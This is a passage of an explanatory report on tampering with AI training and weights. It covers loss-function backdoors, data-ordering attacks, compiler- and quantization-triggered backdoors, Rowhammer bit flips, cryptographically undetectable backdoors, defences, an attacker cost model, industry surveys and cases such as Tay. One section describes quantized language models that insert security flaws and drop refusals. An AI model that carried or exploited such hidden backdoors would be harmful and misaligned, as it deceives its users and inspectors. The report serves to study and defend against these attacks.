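Models are also harder to check than programs. Someone who suspects that a program has been tampered with can recompile it with a different compiler or study the machine code one instruction at a time. A model's weights are numbers, not instructions, so they can't be read this way. Retraining the model is not a reliable check either, because results on graphics processors (GPUs) can differ between runs even when nobody has interfered.

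Models are safer than compilers in one respect. Thompson's alteration copied itself into every later version of the compiler, but a model does not normally build its successor. Developers can get rid of a backdoor by training again from random weights with clean tools and data. If they fine-tune the existing model instead, the backdoor may remain, as Gu and colleagues found when they retrained their road-sign network on Swedish signs.

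### The parts an attacker can change

| Part | What it determines | What tampering can do | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code and loss function | Which answers training favours | Teach a backdoor using clean data | An employee, or a contributor to a library |
| Order of the data | Which examples affect the weights last | Ruin the training or plant a backdoor | Someone who controls the storage or data-loading software |
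| Random numbers | The starting weights, and any layers that stay random | Hide a secret key in the network | An outside firm that does the training |
| Architecture | How the layers connect | Add a hidden route from a trigger to an answer | The network's designer or supplier |
| Weights | The finished model's answers | Change behaviour without any training | A supplier, an intruder, or another user of the same machine |
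| Compilers and numerical conversion | The exact arithmetic of the deployed model | Activate behaviour that the original model lacked | The supplier of the model or of the conversion software |

Outsiders can reach all of these parts through libraries and downloaded model files. On Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing models, anyone can publish a model, and the whole community can download it immediately. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when a user opens the file.

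### A loss function that teaches a backdoor

An attacker who controls the loss function can control what the model learns. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes a hypothetical attacker who gets malicious code into a library that other people use for training. This attacker never sees the data, the training run or the finished model.

During training, the malicious code makes altered copies of the developer's own examples, with a trigger and the attacker's label. It calculates the loss on these copies and adds it to the ordinary loss:

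total loss = α₀ × ordinary loss + α₁ × backdoor loss

If α₁ is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at its real task. The attacker can't adjust the two numbers later, so the code calculates a suitable balance from the gradients during training.

An image classifier trained on ImageNet this way reached 65.3% accuracy, the same as with the unmodified code, and labelled 99% of images with the trigger as "hen". A second model counted the faces in photographs, but when the trigger was present, it identified four particular people instead. It did this with 62% accuracy, compared with 4% for a model without the backdoor. A third model, which classified film reviews as positive or negative, labelled reviews containing a certain name as positive 98% of the time. Reviewers who mentioned the name would set off the backdoor without knowing it.

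Inspecting the dataset would not reveal this attack, because the altered copies exist only while the training code runs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that reading the code would reveal it. But in the three popular libraries they examined, the automatic tests checked only that the loss had the right shape (for example, a single number and not a list), not that its value was correct. The attack also increased training time and memory use, but a developer would notice this only if they knew the normal figures.

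An accidental error in the loss function, such as a plus sign that should be a minus, could pass the same tests, but it would usually ruin the model's accuracy, which would alert developers. The attacker's code preserves the model's accuracy, so developers don't get that warning.

### Clean data in a harmful order

Training moves the weights a little after each batch of examples, so the order of the examples matters. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each example moves it a tenth of the way towards its target. Of 100 examples, 50 have the target +1 and 50 have −1. If the two kinds alternate, the weight stays close to 0. If all the +1 examples come first, the weight ends at about −0.99, almost the same as if they had been left out.

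Developers normally prevent this by shuffling the data, but they rarely check that the shuffling is random. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) tested what an attacker could do by controlling only the order of the training examples. An attacker could gain this control by tampering with the operating system, a disk, the storage software or the code that picks examples. The attacker trains a small model alongside the real one and sorts the examples by how poorly the small model performs on them.

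The table shows accuracy on test data. Each range covers four ways of sorting.

| Task | Normal order | Whole batches reordered | Individual examples reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 categories) | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 categories) | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AG News (news articles) | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

The last column understates the damage because Shumailov and colleagues reported each model's best result, which came after the first pass through the data, before the reordering began. In almost every later pass, the image models did no better than guessing. But reordering whole batches of news articles had almost no effect.

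The team also planted a backdoor using only real, correctly labelled images. They calculated how a batch of poisoned images would change the model's weights, then searched the real data for a batch that would change them in nearly the same way. The trigger worked 91% of the time on average when the attacker could see the model and 68% when the attacker could not, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoning. The results also varied widely between runs, with margins of 13 and 19 percentage points, so this method is less reliable than altering the data.

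Accidents can have a similar effect. If a dataset is sorted by category and a developer forgets to shuffle it, training will favour the categories that come last.

### Honest compilers and dishonest models

Thompson used a compromised compiler on clean programs. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that instead uses a malicious model and unmodified compilers.

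Compilers for AI models rearrange calculations to make them faster. This would change nothing in exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. On a typical computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chen and colleagues first measured the effect on ordinary models. Compilation changed the outputs by around a millionth or less, and in each test all 100 random inputs received the same answer as before.

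They then built models that amplify these tiny differences when a trigger is present. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, the trigger worked every time, while the answers to ordinary inputs stayed the same. The attack succeeded on six models with three compilers. A customer who thoroughly tested the model before compiling it would then be running an untested version.

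Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, with no attacker involved. In 31 of them, they found patterns that made the compiled model give a different answer from the original. They had to search for inputs on which the model's two highest scores were almost equal, so ordinary users would seldom encounter these patterns. Rounding causes the differences by accident, but an attacker could search for such patterns too.

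Quantization gives an attacker more opportunity than compilation does. It stores each weight less precisely so that a large model fits on a small computer. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request if two of its weights add up to more than 2.5. If both weights are 1.4, the sum is 2.8 and the model refuses. When quantization rounds each weight to 1, the sum falls to 2 and the model complies.

In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) exploited this in language models. They trained a model to misbehave and worked out how far its weights could move while probably still rounding to the same values. Within those limits, they retrained the full-precision model to behave well. Quantizing it brought the bad behaviour back. The quantized models inserted security flaws into code at a rate 88.7 percentage points higher than the full-precision ones. The gap was 85.0 points for content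 chosen by the attacker and 30.1 points for refusing harmless requests.

The attack worked on three language models and nine versions of GGUF, a file format then used for more than 70,000 shared models. Volunteers often convert models to GGUF and upload the result. A volunteer who converted an attacked model would pass on a harmful one without tampering with it, and a check of the original would not reveal the problem.

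### Flipped bits

An attacker can also alter the weights while the model is running. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly accesses certain rows of a memory chip until bits in neighbouring rows flip. The program only has to run on the same machine as the model, as another customer's program might in a shared data centre. It doesn't need permission to change the neighbouring rows.

The damage depends on which bit flips. In the common 32-bit format, a weight of 0.9 changes by less than a ten-millionth if the last bit flips, becomes −0.9 if the first does, and becomes about 3.1 × 10³⁸ if the second does. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) gives the same large figure for a weight of 1.5, but in this format flipping the second bit of 1.5 would produce an invalid value.

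According to *GPUHammer* (2025), earlier research found that flipping the second bit of one weight can reduce a model's accuracy by up to 99%, and that almost half of all weights are vulnerable. Failing memory chips and damaged files also flip bits, but an accidental flip hits the second bit only one time in 32, so it would do this kind of damage about one time in 64. An attacker can aim for that bit. *GPUHammer* describes the first such attack on Nvidia GPUs and reports up to eight flipped bits on one card and accuracy losses of up to 80%.

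Planting a backdoor takes more precision than wrecking a model. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) were the first to plant one on real hardware, in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*. *TFL* (2026) extends the idea to language models. It makes a model give false answers to chosen questions while answering others correctly, typically by flipping fewer than 50 bits.

These results may not transfer to other machines. *ROBBIN* (2026) points out that earlier attacks assume the attacker can flip any bit, but only certain bits in a memory chip will flip, and these differ from chip to chip. Hammering also flips bits the attacker did not target, and a single unintended flip can ruin the model. The paper argues that most reported successes come from a single favourable result on one device.

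Newer attacks may avoid this problem. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes one that caused 1,171 bit flips on one type of Nvidia card and 202 on another. The attack used these flips to gain read and write access to the GPU's memory. An attacker with that access could overwrite weights directly, without finding the right bits to flip.

### Tampering and theft

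The attacker in *TFL* needs a copy of the weights to work out which bits to flip. Stealing that copy would break the model's confidentiality but not its integrity, because the owner's model would still work as before. A thief may only want to avoid the cost of training. Rebuilding a model from its answers, as with the credit-risk model in Siva Kumar and colleagues' catalogue, is also theft rather than tampering.

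Stealing a model's weights can still help an attacker tamper with them later, because many attacks on weights require full knowledge of them. If the developers have published the weights, the attacker doesn't need to steal them.

### What "undetectable" means

An expert could still find the extra instructions in Thompson's compiler by examining the machine code. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors in models cannot be detected in any practical amount of time, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

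In one example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm secretly keeps a key that lets it change a few small details in any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The firm could sell this service to applicants.

Suppose an inspector receives a model produced by either honest training or the firm's dishonest version, and has to say which. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient program can do this noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A black-box inspector can only send the model inputs and look at its answers, while a white-box inspector also sees every weight and all the training data.

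Goldwasser and colleagues show how to backdoor any classifier so that a black-box inspector can't detect it. They use digital signatures, which work like Alice's code with a secret key, except that anyone can check a signature with a public key. The firm adds a signature checker to the network. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the model's answer if the signature is valid. Only the firm can make valid signatures, so nobody else can find an input on which the altered model and the original disagree. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. But Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that a white-box inspector could easily find the checker.

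The backdoor that withstands white-box inspection applies to a particular kind of network, called random Fourier features. It has one hidden layer, and each unit in that layer computes

cos(2π(g · x + b))

Here x is the input, g is a list of random numbers and b is another random number. Training sets only the weight of each unit and never changes g or b. The sign of the weighted total gives the answer, for example "approve" or "reject".

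The firm picks a secret key k and chooses each g so that g · k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to the input then shifts the cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign:

cos(2π(g · (x + k) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g · x + b))

For example, if g · x + b is 0.1, the unit's output is about 0.81. If g · k is 3.5, adding the key raises 0.1 to 3.6, and the output becomes about −0.81. The key flips the sign of every unit's output, so the total also changes sign and "reject" becomes "approve".

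The inspector can see every g. In honest training, these points form a smooth, round cloud in many dimensions. The firm's points look the same from almost every direction, but along the direction of k they fall into thin, evenly spaced layers. Detecting the layers without knowing k is called continuous learning with errors. Other researchers had shown that this problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on these lattice problems for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. If someone found a fast way to solve them, the layers would no longer be guaranteed to be hard to detect.

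The firm follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and cheats only when it generates the random numbers. A client who had proof that every other step was correct could still receive a backdoored model. To prevent this, the client would have to supply the random numbers or verify where they came from.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that under standard assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", but their white-box proofs cover only two types of network with a single hidden layer. One is random Fourier features. The proof for the other relies on a different assumption, about finding hidden patterns in random graphs. In both types, the first layer stays random, whereas ordinary training adjusts every layer.

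The Fourier backdoor also has practical weaknesses. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to obtain k, then use it on any other input. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that an outsider without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better. The backdoor therefore gives its owner no special power, even if it is undetectable.

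### From one hidden layer to modern networks

The Fourier backdoor is not hard to build and requires no specialised cryptographic software. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* by building it with two standard numerical libraries. Their statistical tests found no difference between clean and backdoored models, but passing a few tests is much weaker evidence than a proof that covers every efficient test, and they did not try to reproduce the proof.

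Bogdanov and colleagues extended the theory to deep networks. Their clean and backdoored models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would hardly help an inspector tell them apart. The first layer must be random, fixed and much narrower than the input, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. This backdoor also works differently, making the network give two distinct inputs nearly identical outputs, which could produce a false match. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can come close to doing the same.

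In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of ordinary image classifiers that somebody else had trained. They added a weak signal to a small part of each of the final layers and covered it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's trigger worked between 93.5% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the type of network. Three detection methods did little better than guessing.

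They also proved that no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one with the same kind of noise in its weights. Eggen and colleagues object that this is the wrong comparison, because trained models do not naturally contain such noise. The proof does not rule out an inspector noticing that somebody has added noise. The attack also reduced accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and a customer might notice the larger losses.

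Eggen and colleagues used a different method that adds no noise. A network that can tell two categories apart must have an internal direction that separates them. They found that direction and strengthened it by editing only the output layer, so that a trigger could push an image from one category into the other. The attack worked on two common types of image classifier with little loss of accuracy. They believe the attack is undetectable but have not proved it. If they are right that every trained network contains such directions, an attacker can build on features that are already there, like someone who discovers that antlers make a model answer "deer".

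### Why poisoned labels cannot hide a secret rule

An attacker who controls the random numbers or weights can hide things that an attacker who only poisons the training data cannot. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studied backdoors triggered by any input that satisfies a certain rule, rather than by a single word or mark. Blocking known triggers does little against such a backdoor because the attacker can always produce new ones, so the defender needs to know the rule.

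If the rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, the model has to learn it from those examples. A defender with an equally large set of labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the defender fails, but the attack also fails because the model never acquires the backdoor.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. With an easy secret rule, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together as the number of examples increased. Both rates stayed at chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

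Poisoning can still be hard to detect despite the proof, because the defender needs examples of inputs that do and do not set off the backdoor, and someone who doesn't suspect a backdoor will have none. The proof also excludes poisoned inputs designed around a secret key. But it identifies an advantage of tampering with the algorithm, since random numbers and weights can carry a secret that labels cannot.

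### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed adding random noise to several copies of each input and averaging the model's answers. This works if the noise is larger than the change the attacker makes to the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change, and too much noise makes the model useless.

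Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, describe a better approach, which they compare to washing your hands. Washing removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Their example is a program that adds numbers but gives the wrong result for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To find x + y, you choose a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results, which cancels out u. The three steps together go wrong at most 45% of the time, so repeating them with new values of u and taking the most common result gives the right answer almost every time.

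The same idea can protect a model. The user replaces a suspicious input with random inputs whose correct answers together determine the answer to the suspicious one. The random inputs almost certainly don't contain the attacker's trigger. The user doesn't need to see the model's weights or know whether it has a backdoor.

This requires a known mathematical relationship between the correct answers to different inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that their method works when the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or follow a yes-or-no rule from a class that includes small decision trees. The correct labels for photographs and sentences follow no known formula of this kind. The group describes its results as preliminary.

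People often fine-tune image classifiers that are in use on clean data to try to remove a backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues found that this weakened their backdoor in some networks but not reliably in others. Eggen and colleagues tried five other defences against their own backdoor, including removing inactive neurons and adding noise to the weights, and none disabled it without making the model unusable.

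## Why would an attacker choose these targets over others?

Someone who wants an AI system to fail rarely needs to tamper with its training. The finished system accepts inputs, reads documents and runs on ordinary computers, and an attacker can exploit each of these. Tampering with the training data or the algorithm makes sense only if it achieves something that other attacks can't, or achieves the same thing with less effort.

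The table compares both kinds of tampering to four alternatives. Ordinary intrusion means breaking into the surrounding software, for example with a stolen password. The entries describe typical cases, but individual attacks vary widely.

| Route | Access needed | Cost | Delay | Reach | Persistence | Concealment | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with data | A web page, account or domain that feeds the training data | Low per item, but most items never reach training | Often months | Every copy of the model | Until retraining, if later training doesn't weaken it | Good for backdoors, poor for general damage | Find the data and retrain |
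| Tampering with the algorithm | Training code, weights or a supplier's position | Low for an insider, high for an outsider | None for weights, until the next training run for code | Every model made with the altered part | Until someone replaces the part | Good | Restore a clean copy, or retrain |
| Evasion | The ability to submit an input | Often close to nothing | None | One input at a time, though some changes work repeatedly | Until the model changes | The input may stay in the logs | Block the input or update the model |
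| Prompt injection | Text that the model will read | A few dollars | None, or until the model reads the text | Every system that reads the text | Usually one task, longer if an agent saves it | Anyone who finds the text can read it | Delete the text and anything the agent saved |
| Model theft | Many queries, or a copy of the weights | Varies with the model | Minutes to months | The thief's copy only | Permanent | Good if the queries look normal | Impossible, but the original still works |
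| Ordinary intrusion | A password, a software bug or a deceived employee | Varies, with many ready-made tools | Minutes to months | The systems breached | Until the owner evicts the intruder | Varies | Repair the software and restore backups |

### What tampering with training offers

Outsiders supply much of the training data, so an attacker may not need to break in. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI. Only 6.6% said outsiders could access their training data, while 39.5% said outsiders could query their model. On these figures, about six times as many systems are open to evasion as to direct poisoning. But among those who kept their training data closed, about 42% took some of it from public sources, where an attacker could alter it before collection. The survey covered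 companies of all kinds, and most of them depend on the web far less than developers of large language models do.

A single change can affect every copy of a model and, according to the NSA guidance, can also compromise other models that developers build on it. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, 48.1% of participants said they fine-tuned third-party models. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes that copies with the same hidden flaw can fail together, which defeats any safety plan that assumes independent failures.

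Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor, though, so models built on a poisoned one may not inherit it. Other attacks can also spread widely. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) examines AI agents that trade shares after reading the news. One false post reaches every agent that follows the same feed, with no extra work for the attacker. Poisoning has the advantage that it can also reach systems with nothing in common except the model.

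A backdoor can lie dormant until the attacker has a use for it. Matsuoka points out that the person who sets it off need not be the one who planted it, so an attacker could sell the trigger. But the owner may replace the model while the attacker waits. An attack can also lie dormant without poisoned training. Matsuoka describes dormant instructions that an attacker can plant after the model's release, in an agent's saved memory, a plugin or a configuration file.

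Ordinary tests do not reveal a backdoor, so the developer will approve the model and distribute it for the attacker. Some backdoors may be undetectable even to an expert who can see every weight. Concealment matters most to an attacker who needs the flaw to last. A thief who needs only one fraudulent payment has less use for it once the money has moved.

Poisoned data is also harder to remove. Deleting a malicious web page stops it from affecting any system that hasn't read it yet, but deleting a poisoned document after training doesn't change the model's weights. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, warns that malicious data can stay in a system indefinitely. In practice, its effect ends when the developer retires the model or retrains it on clean data. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial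 Attack Risks*, note that developers can restore an earlier version of their data. This helps only if they know roughly when the poison arrived. Some prompt injections are also hard to remove, because deleting the email that carried an instruction doesn't delete what an agent has already copied into its memory.

Finally, it is hard to prove who is to blame. Months may pass between the planting of bad training examples and the failure they cause, and any of the millions of people whose work is in the data could have written them. If investigators do find the examples, the person who wrote them can claim they were a mistake. These difficulties protect an outsider better than an employee, because few people can change a company's training code and its records may show who did. The attack's effect can also give investigators a lead, for example if a backdoor sends data to a certain address or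 a model favours a certain company.

### Why an easier route often wins

An attacker who publishes poisoned text can't be sure that any developer will train on it. Graf and colleagues' estimates suggest that few web comments would reach a training corpus. Unless the developer publishes the data, the attacker may not learn whether the text got in. The next model may be months away, and its later training may weaken the poison's effect. Some backdoors survived that later training in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but the attacker has to guess in advance which kind will survive.

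Lack of feedback is a further handicap. Someone attempting a prompt injection can see how the system responds, reword the text and try again. *SecPO* (2026) describes a way to train language models to resist prompt injection. After that training, the mean successful attack rose from 109 queries and $5.92 to 227 queries and $34.90, and the median cost rose from $2.56 to $13.20. These figures exclude spending on failed attacks, but they show how much successful attackers depend on repeated attempts.

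A poisoner can't make 109 attempts on the developer's model, because each would take a new training run, but they can practise on a substitute. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), choosing the most effective poisoned examples for one small fine-tuning test took about 76 hours on a GPU, which would cost about $150 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. An attacker can therefore afford to practise for fine-tuning, but still doesn't know how closely the substitute resembles the real model.

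Many attackers also have simpler ways to get what they want. Raff and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a hospital's model to miss a cancer. Altering the patient's record takes less effort than altering the scan so that the model misclassifies it. Similarly, a malware writer can disguise a program with ready-made software instead of studying the antivirus model. Matsuoka observes that a company that hosts a model doesn't need a backdoor to collect users' prompts, because it already receives them.

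In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued from real-world evidence that attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients, the standard research method, to evade an intrusion detector. The paper argues that the most practical attacks are simple changes that require no knowledge of the model.

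Raff and colleagues rate classes of attack for the average company by multiplying the probability of an attack by the cost of its consequences. They call evasion realistic unless the attacker would need full knowledge of the system. They regard theft as largely solvable with existing tools, and they put the probability of poisoning close to zero.

That last rating is a judgement, based partly on the idea that an attacker who must alter a lot of data would do better to spend the effort elsewhere. Souly and colleagues' experiments weaken this argument, because a few hundred documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. The hospital example also assumes that the attacker already has access to the hospital's files, since someone who can only publish a web page can't alter patient records.

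### An expected-payoff comparison

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, value an attack by multiplying the profit per victim by the number of victims and subtracting the cost of developing the attack. Comparing poisoning with faster routes also requires the chance of success, the wait and the duration:

expected payoff = p × w × v × T × N − F − c × N

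Here p is the chance that the attack works, and w is the chance that it is still worth anything when it takes effect. The attacker gains v dollars a month from each of N affected systems for T months. F is the fixed cost, and c is the extra cost per system. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Route | p | w | T | F | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning public data | 4% | 50% | 12 months | $20,000 | $0 |
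| Prompt injection | 50% | 100% | ¼ month | $0 | $25 |
| Ordinary intrusion | 20% | 100% | 3 months | $0 | $500 |

With these values, each route wins in one of three situations.

| Route | 1 system worth $10,000 a month | 100 systems worth $500 a month each | 10,000 systems worth $500 a month each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning public data | −$17,600 | −$8,000 | **$1,180,000** |
| Prompt injection | $1,225 | **$3,750** | $375,000 |
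| Ordinary intrusion | **$5,500** | −$20,000 | −$2,000,000 |

Intrusion is worth its high cost per system when a single system is valuable. Prompt injection is the better choice when there are many less valuable systems, because each attempt is cheap. Poisoning has a large fixed cost but no cost per system, so it becomes a better choice than prompt injection at about 240 systems worth $500 a month each. Evasion would be much like prompt injection in this respect.

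The result for 10,000 systems depends heavily on p, which nobody has measured for a real attack on a leading model. If p is 1% instead of 4%, the payoff from poisoning falls to $280,000, and prompt injection pays more. If all 10,000 systems read the same feed, so that one $25 post reaches them all, prompt injection brings in about $625,000. Poisoning then pays more only if p is above roughly 2.2%.

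The two attacks also differ in risk, which an average doesn't show. The poisoner has a 2% chance of gaining almost $60 million and a 98% chance of losing $20,000. If the 10,000 prompt injections succeed or fail independently, about half will work, and the attacker will earn close to the average.

### Five kinds of attacker

A fraudster usually wants money soon and needs better odds than 2%. *Fake News, Real Crashes* puts the cost of generating a false post at under one cent, and the profit from trading ahead of the misled agents at $10 per agent. One type of false post led to the decision the attacker wanted 91% of the time. The attacker does need money to trade with, although the paper says the attack needs no capital. Poisoning becomes more attractive to a fraudster when a system learns continually from its users. If a bank retrains its fraud detector every week on customers' transactions,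 the wait is short and the fraudster can see whether the poisoning is working.

Delay and failure matter less to a state. It could pay for 50 attempts, and if each had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 64% of the time. In reality the attempts would not be independent, because a filter that catches one may catch the rest. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues mention disabling an adversary's infrastructure as a motive for cyberattacks, and a dormant backdoor could be used for that in a crisis. But states are good at ordinary intrusion, which gives them more control and immediate feedback. Poisoning suits a state better when it can't get into the target, or when it wants to influence the everyday answers a model gives to millions of people.

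Protesters may not want money. Raff and colleagues mention owners who poison their own data to discourage others from stealing it. An artist who objects to companies training on her pictures could alter them before posting them. She was going to post them anyway, so altering them takes little extra work, and she doesn't need to know which model will use them or when. She may achieve her aim without damaging any model, if developers avoid her pictures for fear of the poison. But a protester who wants headlines needs a failure that people can see right away, like the one Tay's users got within 24 hours.

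A competitor's choice of target depends on whether it wants a rival's technology or its customers. Stealing a model makes sense only if copying it costs less than building one. Raff and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers copied a translation model for one pair of languages. Copying a service with more than 100 languages would mean repeating this for over 5,000 pairs, and the copy would always lag behind the original. To win customers, a competitor could instead fill the web with claims that its own product is better. Such claims need no trigger, and in Graf and colleagues' tests most of them survived rewriting by a language model. The company could also pass them off as marketing. Planting a backdoor in a rival's model would be much riskier, because a company has assets to lose and an obvious motive.

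An insider has the access that the others lack. Suppose an engineer can alter the training code immediately, with an 80% chance of success. If the tampering affects 100 systems worth $500 a month each and goes undetected for a year, the expected gain is $480,000. The main deterrent is punishment. If the engineer has a 10% chance of being caught, and would count prison and a lost career as a $5 million loss, the expected loss of $500,000 outweighs the gain. An angry employee may not make this calculation, and an employee who does make it may prefer to copy a customer database, which is easier to sell than a backdoor.

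### What practitioners fear

In 2020, companies worried about poisoning but were doing little about it. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations and asked each which attack would affect it most. Poisoning came first with ten votes, followed by model stealing with six. Model inversion and backdoors had four each, membership inference three and adversarial examples two. The published votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.

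The researchers suggest that Tay's fame may explain the result. A financial technology company told them it feared inappropriate recommendations "like attack on Tay". No organisation chose an attack on the supply chain, although 26 of the 28 built their systems with other people's machine-learning frameworks or services. Most still put ordinary security first. One analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main threats and said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

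Respondents to more recent surveys cited exposure of private data far more often than tampering. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025), 52% of 300 IT and security professionals named data exposure as their top concern, while 12% named damage to a model's integrity and 10% named data poisoning. *The Attack Surface*, based on a survey by the security company Darktrace, reports 61% for data exposure, 34% for risks to model integrity, including poisoning, and 23% for risks in the AI supply chain. Darktrace's respondents could evidently choose several concerns, so its higher figures do not show that fear of poisoning has grown.

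In 2026, the consulting firm PwC asked 3,934 business and technology leaders how prepared they felt for cyber threats. Markovic (2026), in *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*, reports that they felt least prepared for attacks on AI systems, though a company can feel unprepared for an attack it has never experienced.

In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) found that concern about attacks on machine learning was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. But they surveyed only 12 professionals, and in one of their two comparisons the results for the two backgrounds were close. The probability of seeing a link at least that strong by chance was 3.5% for security and 5.6% for machine learning, just below and just above the conventional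 5% limit.

The NSA guidance calls the purchase of expired domains a "viable threat from low-resource threat actors", though this warning is based on research into what attackers could do, not on recorded attacks. The guidance also tells developers to protect their data against insiders from the moment it is collected.

One survey appears to measure how often data poisoning happens. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) reports that 26% of 3,001 security managers in the US and UK said their organisations had been victims. Censuswide, a polling company, ran the survey for ISMS.online, which sells a compliance platform. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* suggests sabotage as one possible motive.

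The 26% figure is hard to accept as a count of attacks. In the same survey, only 20% reported a deepfake or cloning incident in the previous year. In Darktrace's survey, which the Cloud Security Alliance also describes, nearly 62% of organisations reported deepfake attacks and 32% reported prompt injection. Poisoning takes longer than deepfakes and is harder to notice, so it would be surprising if it were more common. Some managers may have counted accidental bad data or prompt injections as poisoning, while others may unknowingly have a backdoored model. The first error would raise the figure and the second would lower it, so the survey is not even a rough measure of how often poisoning occurs.

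## Have attackers actually tampered with training data or algorithms?

People have openly tried to corrupt the data that AI systems learn from, and at least one company has accused an insider of sabotaging its training. It is much harder to show that any such tampering changed a model the public uses. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. The table compares the best-known cases by whether someone tampered on purpose, whether the tampering reached training, and whether it changed a model.

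| Case | Deliberate? | Reached training? | Changed a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse (2016) | Yes, though some may have been playing | Probably, in part | Unclear |
| Artists alter their pictures to mislead image generators | Yes | Unknown | Unknown outside experiments |
| Poison Fountain offers websites faulty code for AI crawlers to collect (2026) | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
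| Reddit users invented the death of Donald Trump (2026) | Yes | No sign of it | No, a search tool read false pages |
| The Pravda network floods the web with pro-Russian articles | Yes, but its aim is disputed | Probably | Disputed |
| Somebody published text that allegedly weakened a DeepSeek model (2025) | Yes, allegedly | Claimed | Claimed |
| An intern allegedly sabotaged training at ByteDance (2024) | The company says so, the intern denies it | Yes, according to the company | Only in a research project |
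| Attackers hid malicious code in machine-learning packages and model files | Yes | No | No, they wanted the computers |

### Tay and the repeat command

There is only weak evidence that Microsoft's chatbot Tay, the usual real-world example of poisoning, learned its worst posts. Microsoft had built filters and stress-tested Tay before launching it in March 2016, but in less than a day it was posting praise of Hitler. CNN (2016) reported that users could tell Tay to "repeat after me" and it would post whatever they wrote. That command works whether or not the model has learned anything, so posts produced this way are not evidence of poisoning.

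Tay picked up new language from its conversations, according to CNN, and some users found other ways to get it to agree with hateful statements. In a statement archived by the AI Incident Database, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability. The statement doesn't specify how much of the abuse Tay had learned and how much came from repeating users' words. Only the learned part would be data poisoning, since the rest was misuse of a working feature.

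### Text a model learned and text it looked up

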